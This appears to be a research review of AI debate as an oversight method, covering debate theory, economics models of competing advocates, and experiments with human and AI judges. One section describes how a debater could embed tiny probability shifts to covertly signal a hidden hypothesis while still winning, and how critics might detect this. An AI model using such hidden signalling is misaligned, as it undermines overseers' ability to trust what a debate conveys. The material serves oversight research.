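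In one example, a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If the proposer says that 66 of the papers do, the critic picks one of the 66 at random. If the claim is false, at least 17 of them must be wrong, so the critic has at least a one in four chance of picking one of those. If the proposer says that only 50 papers support the claim, the critic objects that a single mistake among them would overturn it, and the judge rejects the claim.

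For other kinds of argument, the critic calculates how often to pick each part. If every step is at most ρ-sensitive and the argument has *d* levels, he exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that minimum is one in 64, and 191 debates give at least a 95% chance of catching the proposer. Checking every part at the lowest level would take 99³ checks, or almost a million.

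This guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each speaker whatever the other one does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better for these arguments. Any such protocol needs at least on the order of ρ^*d* queries in total to find the flaw reliably, counting both the judge's questions to people and the critic's own predictions of what a person would say.

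The critic in this protocol doesn't need to know anything about the subject. He measures how sensitive the argument is and picks parts at random, and a judge with a computer could do both himself. The protocol is therefore close to one-sided justification with well-chosen random questions. Li and colleagues note that the robustness condition of Chen and colleagues is a special case of their own at a single level.

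On such questions, an opponent adds knowledge of where the flaw is. If the critic can search the whole argument by predicting how a person would judge each step, doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgement, while the random method needs about ρ^*d*. Li and colleagues leave open whether some protocol could make better use of a critic who can solve the same problems as the proposer but can't search the whole argument.

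### Correct verdicts from slanted debates

All these results measure a protocol by its verdicts. Holland and colleagues showed in September 2026 that a debate can lead to the correct verdict and still give the judge information that the proposer chose for another purpose. In one of their examples, a proposer who argues that a bridge is unsafe also wants to suggest that poor maintenance is to blame, and he can prove his case with evidence that points to maintenance.

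In the version of doubly-efficient debate where the proposer states a probability at each step, he can signal whether a hidden hypothesis is true by adding a small amount Δ to every probability if it is and subtracting Δ if it isn't. As long as Δ is less than 1/(16*d*), an honest critic has almost no chance of a successful objection, and the proposer wins about as often as he would without the shifts. But the information the shifts reveal grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, so with enough steps the judge could work out whether the hypothesis is true.

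With *K* = 1, the largest safe shift is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Shifts this small would need on the order of six million steps to reveal much. The result is also purely theoretical, and it measures what the debate reveals, which a human judge may not notice.

A lone speaker has at least as much freedom to slant a true case, so the problem doesn't favour one-sided justification. An opponent can help if the rules let him object to a pattern of errors. Holland and colleagues propose letting the critic challenge the average error over the last *W* steps, which exposes a constant shift of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more. The window has to be longer than 256 steps before it catches any shift that would otherwise be safe for the proposer, and the judge has to check every step in it. A proposer could still avoid detection by shifting some figures up and others down so that the shifts average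 zero.

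## What if speakers must find evidence, can hide it or can lie?

In the five-aspect model, both speakers start with all the evidence and are limited only by time. In many real disputes, a company hides a bad test result, an agency never looks for one, or an expert lies. Economists have mostly studied these problems separately, and in several of their models a single speaker can do as well as two.

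### Scepticism in place of an opponent

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when competition between speakers reveals everything they know. The speakers in their model can withhold evidence but can't forge it, and they have time to show all of it.

Suppose a seller has a test report that rates his machine from 1 to 5, with each rating equally likely, and he wants the buyer to think the machine is as good as possible. If the buyer takes silence to mean an average machine, rated 3, then sellers with a 4 or a 5 will show their reports. Silence now implies an average rating of 2, so a seller with a 3 will show his report too. A seller with a 2 then does the same, and only sellers with a 1 stay silent. A buyer who assumes that any silent seller has a 1 therefore learns every rating from one speaker. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gave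 an early version of this argument.

The buyer needs to know what the seller wants and what evidence the seller has. Suppose only half of the sellers have a report, and the buyer can't tell which. Sellers with a 1 or a 2 can now stay silent and pass for sellers without a report, and the buyer's best estimate after silence is about 2.6. If a rival firm has a copy of every report and wants the buyer to think badly of the machine, the rival will show the 1s and 2s while the seller shows the 4s and 5s. The buyer then learns everything he could from the existing reports.

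The rival also protects a buyer who isn't sceptical at all. If the buyer always treats silence as a 3, a lone seller can pass off a 1 as average, but the rival will correct the mistake. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition helps if the speakers' interests are opposed enough that, whenever the judge is about to make a mistake, at least one speaker prefers the right decision and can prove that it is right. Two rival firms that sell machines with the same hidden defect don't meet this condition, because neither gains by mentioning the defect.

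### How much a speaker has to prove

A seller with a test report can prove exactly how good his machine is. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) asked how much proof is necessary if the speakers take turns and the judge knows very little about what they want.

Suppose a council has to build a school on the better of two sites, North or South. It hears two landowners. One gains if the council chooses North and the other gains if it chooses South, but the council doesn't know which is which. The first landowner names a site. The council accepts it unless the second landowner produces evidence that the other site is better.

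If North is better and the first landowner wants South, the second wants North and will refute any false claim the first makes. If the first landowner wants North, he tells the truth and the second cannot refute him. The council makes the right choice in both cases without finding out who wanted what.

The council can't do this with only one landowner. If he shows no evidence, he may be hiding facts that favour North or facts that favour South, and the council doesn't know which to suspect. Scepticism works only if the judge knows which way the speaker wants to mislead him.

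The second landowner also needs less evidence than a lone speaker would, because he only has to disprove the first one's claim, as in Lipman's example of the 1,000 possible amounts of damages. Lipman and Seppi found that surprisingly little proof is enough if the judge knows that the speakers want different things. A lone speaker does equally well if the judge knows what he wants and he can always prove that the facts favour him at least as much as they really do.

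### Hearing the parties or investigating

A judge could also ignore the parties and look for evidence himself. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared the two approaches, assuming that the judge is, on average, as well informed as the parties. He found that hearing the parties is strictly better, because the judge can decide which party has the burden of proof and so loses if neither proves anything.

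In a simplified example, a builder and a client are in a dispute, and each is equally likely to be in the right. The builder has proof 80% of the time when he is right, and the client has proof 40% of the time when she is right. A judge who investigates would find the proof 60% of the time, whoever is right.

When the judge investigates and finds nothing, he can only guess, so he is wrong in 20% of cases. When he hears the parties and neither has proof, the client is probably right, because a builder who was right would usually have proof. The judge should therefore rule for the client, and he is wrong only when the builder is right but has no proof, which happens in 10% of cases.

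| Who provides the evidence | Errors if the parties have proof 80% and 40% of the time | Errors if both have proof 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 20% | 20% |
| Both parties | 10% | 20% |
| The builder alone | 10% | 20% |
| The client alone | 30% | 20% |

Shin attributes the advantage to increasing returns from a party's information. In the example, the judge's errors depend only on the better-informed party. Every improvement in the builder's evidence reduces those errors, but giving the client more evidence doesn't help until she has proof more often than the builder. Each improvement in the evidence the judge finds himself reduces errors by the same amount, however much he already finds.

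The last two rows of the table count against debate, though. If the judge knows that the builder is better informed, he does as well hearing only the builder as hearing both parties. If he doesn't know which party is better informed, he will be wrong 20% of the time, the same as if he had investigated.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that whether the adversarial or the inquisitorial procedure is more accurate depends on how the evidence is distributed. In their adversarial model, each party presents the most favourable piece of evidence it can find, and the judge takes the midpoint of the two. In the inquisitorial model, the judge investigates and averages everything he finds. If ten pieces of evidence are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, the midpoint has less than half the variance of the average. If they follow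 a bell curve, the midpoint has almost twice the variance, because the extremes are then often flukes.

### Who will look for the evidence?

In the models so far, speakers already have their evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) considered speakers who must be paid to look for it and whose pay can depend only on the final decision.

Suppose a ministry can raise a budget, cut it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for raising it and evidence for cutting it. Searching for either kind takes effort worth 100 to the searcher and succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the other search. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the ministry leaves the budget alone, as it would if it had learned nothing.

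This makes it hard to motivate one person to search on both sides. The ministry can't reward him when the budget stays the same, because he could then earn the money without doing anything. If it pays him a bonus for any change, his second search may undo the effect of his first. With *q* = 30%, searching on one side leads to a change 30% of the time, and searching on both sides leads to one 42% of the time. The second search raises his chance of a bonus by only 12 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least 100/0.12, or about 833.

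The ministry could instead hire one advocate for raising the budget and another for cutting it, and pay each only if the decision goes his way. An advocate never wins without searching. If he searches, he wins 21% of the time, when he finds evidence and his opponent doesn't, so a bonus of about 476 is enough to make searching worthwhile.

| Chance that a search succeeds | Chance of a change after one search | Chance of a change after both | Expected pay for one investigator | Expected pay for two advocates |
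|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 225 | 200 |
| 30% | 30% | 42% | 350 | 200 |
| 40% | 40% | 48% | 600 | 200 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No bonus works | 200 |

The advocates never cost more than the value of their effort, whereas the single investigator costs more as the searches become more likely to succeed. When the chance of success is 50% or more, no bonus will make him search on both sides.

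A single investigator who searches both sides may also hide evidence. If he finds something on each side, he can report only one of the findings and collect his bonus for a change that is a mistake. An advocate would also like to hide evidence against his own side, but his opponent is looking for that evidence.

One investigator does as well if the ministry can pay him for the evidence he finds. It could offer him 100/*q* for each finding, and his expected pay for both searches would be 200. In practice, it may be hard to specify in a contract what counts as a finding. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that depend on the information provided as well as the decision. Advocates are still better in that analysis, because people who already care about the outcome cost less to hire than impartial ones.

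A judge with only one adviser faces a similar choice. In Che and Kartik's *Opinions as Incentives* (2009), the adviser wants the same thing as the judge but starts with a different opinion about the facts. The more they disagree, the harder the adviser looks for evidence that might change the judge's mind, but the more he hides evidence that doesn't support his own view. The judge does best with an adviser who disagrees with him somewhat. If he could add a second adviser on the other side, he might get that effort and lose less of the evidence.

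### When nobody can prove anything

In all these models, a speaker can back up what he says. In Krishna and Morgan's 2001 paper *A model of expertise*, experts know the truth but cannot prove it, so any claim may be a lie. The judge consults two experts in turn, and the second hears what the first has said.

Suppose the judge wants to estimate a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. An expert knows the number but wants the judge's estimate to be 0.1 higher. If the judge believed exact figures, the expert would always add 0.1. Speaking alone, the most he can credibly tell the judge is whether the number is above or below 0.3. The judge then estimates 0.65 if told it is above and 0.15 if told it is below. If the number is exactly 0.3, the expert wants an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between the two. He therefore prefers 0.65 for any higher number and 0.15 for any lower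 one, so he has no reason to lie.

If a second expert also wants a higher estimate, he won't correct the first one's exaggeration. Krishna and Morgan proved that when two experts are biased in the same direction, the judge does at least as well by consulting only the less biased one.

Consulting both experts always helps when their biases are opposed, but a single reply isn't enough to bring out the whole truth. Suppose the true number is 0.4, the first expert wants an estimate of 0.5 and the second wants 0.3. The judge could accept the first expert's figure unless the second objects, and lower it by 0.2 if he does. With a smaller reduction, the second expert would object even to true figures. But the first expert can claim 0.7, wait for the objection, and get the 0.5 he wanted.

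Krishna and Morgan found that the judge may learn the exact number if the first expert can answer the objection. For example, suppose the second expert can object by naming a lower figure. If the first expert accepts it, the judge uses it. If the first expert insists on his original figure, the judge uses a number 0.2 above that original figure.

- If the first expert truthfully says 0.4 and the second replies with 0.3, the first will insist, since he prefers 0.6 to 0.3. The second expert would have been better off accepting 0.4.
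- If the first expert claims 0.7 and the second replies with 0.3, the first will back down, since insisting would lead to 0.9, which is too high even for him. He would have been better off telling the truth.

This rule needs some changes near the top of the range, where the judge can't go 0.2 higher. It also requires him to know how biased each expert is.

### Competing experts in the laboratory

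*Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) tested competing experts in an experiment with 324 students. The students had 60 seconds to answer each maths problem, which came from a university admissions test and had two possible answers. They gained 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a problem blank.

For each problem, the experimenters picked two participants as experts and showed them the correct answer. One earned 50 cents for every student who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every student who didn't. The other had the opposite incentives. Both could lie, and the students knew the experts were opponents but not which one was paid for correct answers.

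In the basic version, each expert named an answer. In other versions, experts received a fixed penalty for every lie, or the experimenters replaced false answers with true ones before the students saw them, either always or with 50% probability. In a version close to sequential debate, the experts took turns giving reasons, up to three times each, and the students read a transcript. A control group worked without experts.

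| What the experts did or faced | Increase in the chance of a correct answer, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Named an answer, nothing else | 14 |
| 50% chance of a check | 23 |
| 50% chance of a check, with a $1 penalty if caught lying | 46 |
| Exchanged reasons, free of charge | 44 |
| $1 penalty for every lie | 51 |
| $5 penalty for every lie | 50 |
| $15 penalty for every lie | 56 |

The first figure isn't statistically significant, but it understates the effect of competition. It appears to come from an analysis that separates out the problems on which both experts told the truth, and on those the students' chance of a correct answer rose by a further 37 points. Across all problems, the regression shows a significant gain in accuracy of roughly 27 points but no significant gain in earnings. This may be because some students answered problems they would otherwise have left blank, and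 blanks count as wrong in the measure of accuracy but cost the student nothing.

According to the theory, the students should have ignored the experts in the basic version. Instead, they seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed were telling the truth. This was usually a good guess, since both experts lied about the same problem only twice.

Penalties for lying did more than competition alone. Even a $1 penalty made experts about 41 percentage points more likely to tell the truth, although an expert could earn up to $5.50 by misleading a typical group of 11 students. But the experimenters could punish every lie because they knew the answers. A judge who knew the answers wouldn't need experts, so penalties are mainly useful when the truth may come out later or when someone can check a few of the claims.

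Exchanging reasons helped the students without any such check. The expert on their side always told the truth and the other always lied, so the exchange didn't make the experts more honest. The students always got two conflicting answers, and they chose between them more accurately after reading the arguments.

These comparisons don't show that two experts are better than one, because the control group had no expert. The closest figure Boudreau and McCubbins give for one expert comes from an earlier experiment by Boudreau, in which students answered 83% of the problems correctly. In that experiment, the experimenters corrected every false statement and fined the expert $2 for each one, so an opponent would have had nothing to refute.

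Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, used the same experiments to see which students benefited and on which problems. They called a problem difficult if fewer than half of the control group answered it correctly, and grouped the students by maths score. The table gives their estimates of average earnings per problem, a few of which exceed the 50-cent maximum.

| | Weaker students | Stronger students | Easy problems | Difficult problems |
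|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 cents | 16 cents | 29 cents | 2 cents |
| Experts name an answer | 7 cents | 19 cents | 25 cents | 13 cents |
| Experts exchange reasons | 27 cents | 34 cents | 45 cents | 12 cents |
| $1 penalty for lying | 28 cents | 32 cents | 44 cents | 36 cents |
| $15 penalty for lying | 35 cents | 36 cents | 53 cents | 40 cents |

The weaker students gained nothing from hearing only the experts' two answers, but they gained a great deal when the experts exchanged reasons. On difficult problems, however, students earned no more after reading the reasons than after hearing only the answers. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the arguments were too hard to follow, or that the experts ended up accusing each other of lying. Penalties still worked on these problems, because a student who trusts the experts doesn't have to understand the solution.

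## Do judges who lack the evidence or start with a false belief do better after a debate?

The students in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments could see each maths problem and try to solve it themselves. In most early experiments on AI debate, only the speakers could see the picture or story. Judges who can't see the evidence have usually been more accurate after a debate than after hearing one speaker. Later experiments asked people about facts on which they already had an opinion. Debate helped them too, but mainly by keeping people who were already right from changing their answers. It corrected wrong answers no more often than a single speaker did.

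### A picture seen through a few pixels

Irving, Christiano and Amodei ran the first of these experiments in 2018 with small pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program they had trained to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels. Two AI debaters saw the whole picture, and each named a digit, one of them correctly. The debaters took turns revealing a pixel until the judge had seen four or six, and the judge then picked one of the two digits.

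With random pixels and no debaters, the judge recognised 48.2% of the digits from four pixels and 59.4% from six. After a debate, its accuracy was 85.2% with four pixels and 88.9% with six. Part of this rise may come from an easier choice, since the judge picked between two digits after a debate but among ten without one. The figures also compare debate with random pixels, not with pixels chosen by a lone speaker, so we can't tell from them whether the opponent helped.

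### Questions about a story the judge hasn't read

In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested whether written arguments help human judges answer questions about a long text they haven't fully read. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, people who knew the text wrote one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges did no better with these arguments than without them. *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions* added a round of counter-arguments, which made no difference either.

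Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection, all about science-fiction stories, but ran longer debates with more experienced speakers. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from a university debate team, served as both speakers and judges. Judges saw only the parts of the story that the speakers revealed, and could ask questions before ending the session. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy. Debates were about a third shorter and revealed about 40% less of the story, so seeing more of it doesn't explain why judges did better after debates.

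The researchers held debates from February 2023 but added consultancies only in June, so the two conditions weren't perfectly matched. If the judges improved with practice, the later start should have favoured consultancy.

When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, Michael and colleagues found no difference between the protocols. They suggest GPT-4 may not yet have been good enough at arguing or deceiving. Khan and colleagues found a difference with a later version, GPT-4 Turbo. They had it write 16 versions of each speech and used the one that a model without access to the story rated most persuasive. In their main test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

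| Speakers | Judges | After a debate | After a consultancy | With no speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | Not measured |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

For the human judges in the second row, the gap between debate and consultancy is unlikely to be due to chance. If the protocols were equally good, a gap this large would appear about once in 1,000 experiments when the judges only read transcripts (p = 0.001), and about once in 20 when they could also ask questions (p = 0.048). But each person judged many cases and each question came up several times, so the 953 judgements provide less evidence than 953 independent ones would.

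Asking questions didn't make people more accurate after a debate. A consultant helped them a good deal compared with the 60% accuracy they had with no speaker, although that figure comes from a separate set of 24 questions. GPT-4 Turbo gained much less from a consultant. It was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story itself. Debate raised its accuracy about three fifths of the way from guessing to that level, and consultancy raised it only about an eighth of the way.

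As Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive speeches, GPT-4 Turbo judged debates more accurately but consultancies less accurately. Persuasive consultants can mislead the judge when they defend the wrong answer, as consultants did half the time in both experiments.

Judges also made mistakes for different reasons after a debate than after a consultancy. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 cases in which a person chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the mistakes after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. Such a judge can't tell whether the consultant is hiding a passage or no such passage exists. In 67% of the mistakes after a debate, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotes. Michael and colleagues found a similar contrast with human speakers. Better debaters could avoid many of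 the mistakes in debates, but a better dishonest consultant would hide the evidence better.

### Quotes as evidence

The speakers in both experiments could say whatever they liked about the story and could also quote from it. A program checked each quote against the text and showed the judge which ones matched word for word. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, each debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn from stories that averaged 27,700 characters. Both debaters' quotes in a round therefore revealed at most 1.8% of a story of average length.

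A verified quote is like a report in the five-aspect model, since a speaker can withhold it but can't forge it. Debaters can still argue about what it means. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain abandoned his crew. One debater quotes a sentence in which he leaves in the only lifeboat. The sentence is genuine, but it may be misleading if he returns with help two pages later.

A debater can't prove with short quotes that the captain never came back, because that would mean showing the whole story. But if the claim is false, an opponent who has read the story can refute it by quoting one sentence that shows he returned. Lipman described the same advantage for claims and refutations. A judge who hears only a consultant has to ask the right question and hope for an honest answer.

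Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotes mattered by running debates and consultancies with arguments alone, quotes alone, or both. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotes alone, under both protocols. A speaker defending a wrong answer can use arguments to invent a story in which that answer is right, but a speaker limited to quotes has to find real sentences that support it, and there may not be many.

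In about a quarter of the human judges' mistakes after a debate, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes, and in 14% it required a large inference beyond the text. Some AI judges also gave weight to quotes marked as unverified, although they were instructed to trust only verified ones.

Khan and colleagues expect that debates in other fields will need comparable evidence to be useful, such as experimental data in physics. Their positive results therefore apply to disputes in which a short, checkable piece of evidence can show that a speaker is wrong. They may not apply to questions that depend on hundreds of published papers.

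### Did the replies help?

These experiments only partly test sequential debate. Debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment took turns after their opening statements, but those in Khan and colleagues' experiment spoke simultaneously in every round. The five-aspect model, in which simultaneous debate is slightly worse than hearing one speaker, is a poor guide here because debaters have plenty of opportunity to reply over three rounds.

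However, the AI judges may not have needed the replies. When Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to six, AI judges were most accurate after one or two. In a one-round simultaneous debate, neither debater replies to anything, so the judge's advantage must come from seeing the evidence for both sides. With more rounds, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same, while weaker judges became less accurate. Under consultancy, judges became more accurate with more rounds, perhaps because asking questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant.

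Replies may matter more to human judges. In 26% of these judges' mistakes after a debate, the debater with the correct answer hadn't responded adequately to the opponent. Michael and colleagues found that in a third of such mistakes, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing his mind, so nobody could challenge his final reasoning. None of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues said they usually decided after the first round. But neither group of researchers compared debates that included replies with otherwise identical debates that didn't.

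### Judges with an opinion about the facts

The judges in these experiments had no reason to favour either answer, since the questions were about fictional stories that they hadn't read. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge's initial estimate was between 45% and 55%. People who judge real disputes often start with a firmer view, which may be wrong.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judges with different prior beliefs assessed 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. From 650 people who completed a survey, the study recruited 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Each judge said whether a claim was true, went through three rounds with either two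 AI speakers (debate) or one (one-sided justification), and then answered again. Judges could ask questions in both formats.

The speakers, both versions of GPT-4o, could cite web pages, but these were weaker evidence than quotes from a story. The researchers included misinformation sites to give the speaker with the wrong answer something to cite, so a link showed only that someone had made a claim.

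| Judges | Before a debate | After a debate | Before a consultancy | After a consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Each protocol had 448 sessions. The overall gap of ten percentage points between the final figures is statistically significant (p < 0.01), as is the 15-point gap for mainstream judges, but the gap of about five points for sceptics is not (p = 0.2).

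Debate raised accuracy by seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, which may be due to chance, so debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges. Rahman and colleagues conclude that mainstream judges benefit most from debate, but a test of whether the advantage depended on the judge's views was not significant (p = 0.13).

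The sceptics are also a weak test of what happens when a judge starts with a false belief, because they were right about 62% of the claims before the debate, almost as often as the mainstream judges. Many claims were about details that don't follow from a general view of the pandemic, such as how long droplets stay in the air.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers didn't assign judges to protocols at random. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore also had more practice. Their initial answers were only slightly more accurate, but those answers reflect what they knew about COVID-19 rather than how well they weighed arguments. Some of the ten-point gap may come from how the debate judges were selected.

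Debate also gave judges a better sense of how likely they were to be right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the truth, so lower scores are better. The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates. After consultancies, in which they heard a single adviser, it rose from 0.266 to 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

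### Judges who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues looked for judges with false beliefs more directly in their October 2026 experiment. They wrote pairs of statements about ten technologies and scientific discoveries. For example, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which should be hard to believe for people who think nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The alternative was that the government had funded exploratory research and given up. Each judge first reported a general belief about the topic and then chose between the two specific statements.

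The judges then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned one copy as a consultant, and chose again. The debaters spoke simultaneously for three rounds. Each speaker had 100 words per turn under both protocols, so a debate could contain twice as much argument as a consultancy. Nobody checked the speakers' evidence.

| Judges | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
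| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Consultancy, true general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, false general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

The comparison between debate and consultancy uses only 172 of the experiment's 507 human judgements. The others come from people who were tested on a related question or discussed the debate with other judges.

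Carro and colleagues analyzed each protocol with McNemar's test, which uses only the judges who changed their answers. After a debate, 19 judges switched to the correct statement and 4 away from it. If the debate had no effect, switches in either direction would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would be rare. The result remains significant after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.028). After a consultancy, 16 judges switched to the correct statement and 18 away from it.

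A significant change under one protocol and none under the other doesn't prove that the protocols differ. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. It finished nine points higher, but a gap of that size between such small groups would arise by chance about one time in four. The debate group also improved by nearly 19 points more, which is better evidence for debate, although this difference is only just significant without a correction for multiple tests.

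Two other groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before any discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 judges and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other group of 105. Across all 324 judges, it rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about 10 percentage points is a better estimate of the improvement than the first group's 16 points, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison with consultancy remains uncertain because only 80 people heard a consultant.

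The judges with a false general belief improved the most, but they also had the most room to improve, since only one in five had chosen the correct statement at first. After the debate they were still right less than half the time, and their improvement isn't significant after the correction.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes what people believe about the wider topic. Another 89 judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. The 58.4% isn't significantly better than guessing, and the two questions may not have been equally hard, so it is unclear whether the correction extends beyond the statement debated.

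### Keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones

A protocol can produce an overall gain by correcting wrong answers or by protecting right ones. Both studies report percentages in enough detail to calculate how many judges switched from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The debate figures for Carro and colleagues combine the three groups.

| | Right answers that stayed right | Wrong answers that the judge corrected |
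|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 240 of 283 (85%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 190 of 275 (69%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 132 of 157 (84%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 23 of 41 (56%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

In both experiments, judges who started out wrong were no more likely to correct themselves after a debate than after a consultancy. The advantage of debate came from judges who started out right, because a single speaker talked many more of them out of the correct answer.

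The consultancies run by Rahman and colleagues suggest why. Judges who started out wrong changed their minds 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer, but only 19% of the time when the consultant was wrong too. Debate falls between the two, since the judge always hears the correct side but also hears someone defend his mistake. Among judges who started out right, 90% kept their answer if the consultant agreed with them, but only 49% did if the consultant argued for the wrong answer. In debates, where another speaker defended the correct answer, 85% kept it.

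A lone consultant who knows the truth and tells it is therefore better than a debate at correcting a judge's false belief. At the rates in this experiment, consultants who were right about 70% of the time would have matched debate's overall accuracy.

Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after a consultancy and from 58 to 68 after a debate. A judge who hears only one side may not realise how much he needs to hear from the other.

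### AI judges with prior knowledge

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight AI models, which chose a statement before and after reading. Most of the models already knew the facts, so their accuracy could not improve much. In a second version, the researchers told each model to answer as someone with a particular general belief, true or false.

| AI judge | No assigned belief, before and after a debate | Assigned false belief, before and after a debate |
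|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 25.2% → 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 44.7% → 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | 11.3% → 17.5% |

When judges have no assigned belief, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline falls just short of significance (p = 0.068). Its accuracy fell slightly more after a consultancy than after a debate, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so this judge did worse under both protocols than when answering directly.

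Much of the decline in the three small models came from a bias toward whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. The figures in the table average the two orders.

The results for assigned beliefs are harder to interpret because the models had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false statement may just have been following the first instruction. Claude Sonnet 4 followed its assigned belief more closely after a debate than after a consultancy, whether the belief was true or false. Its accuracy with a false belief was 11% after a debate and 21% after a consultancy, compared with 92% and 75% with a true belief.

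Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges on their COVID-19 claims. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as the human judges. When the researchers told it to answer as one of those judges, with that person's background and opinions, it was right 78.5% of the time. Every type of AI judge did better after a debate than after a consultancy. A small Qwen model had the largest gap, 19 points, but it was only sometimes more accurate after a debate than with no speaker at all.

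The results may differ from those of the story experiments because of what the judges already knew. GPT-4 Turbo hadn't read the stories, so the debaters' quotes gave it information it lacked. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the models probably knew most of the facts from their training, and a debate gave them a skilful argument against each one. The researchers suggest this explanation, but they didn't test it by hiding the facts from only some judges.

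## Does debate help a weaker judge who can see the whole problem?

In the story experiments, the judges lacked facts that the speakers had. A judge can also have every fact but lack the skill to use them, like someone who can read a computer program line by line but can't tell whether it works. Debate has helped some AI judges in this position, mainly when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, but other judges gained nothing. Earlier experiments exaggerated the advantage of debate by making the lone speaker defend a wrong answer half the time.

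### The cost of assigning a wrong answer

Suppose a judge agrees with 90% of consultants who are right and 70% of those who are wrong, and picks the correct side 75% of the time after a debate. If the experimenter assigns the consultant a wrong answer half the time, the judge's accuracy after a consultancy is (90% + 30%)/2 = 60%, so debate looks much better. If the consultant instead chooses which side to argue and is right 84% of the time, the judge's accuracy rises to 80.4% and debate looks worse, even though the judge is no better at telling right consultants from wrong ones.

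| Out of 1,000 answers, 840 of them correct | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 756 | 630 |
| Correct answers rejected (false rejections) | 84 | 210 |
| Wrong answers accepted (false acceptances) | 112 | 40 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 48 | 120 |
| Accuracy | 80.4% | 75% |

In this example, consultancy gives more correct verdicts overall but almost three times as many false acceptances, so a developer who uses the verdicts to train the speaker may still prefer debate.

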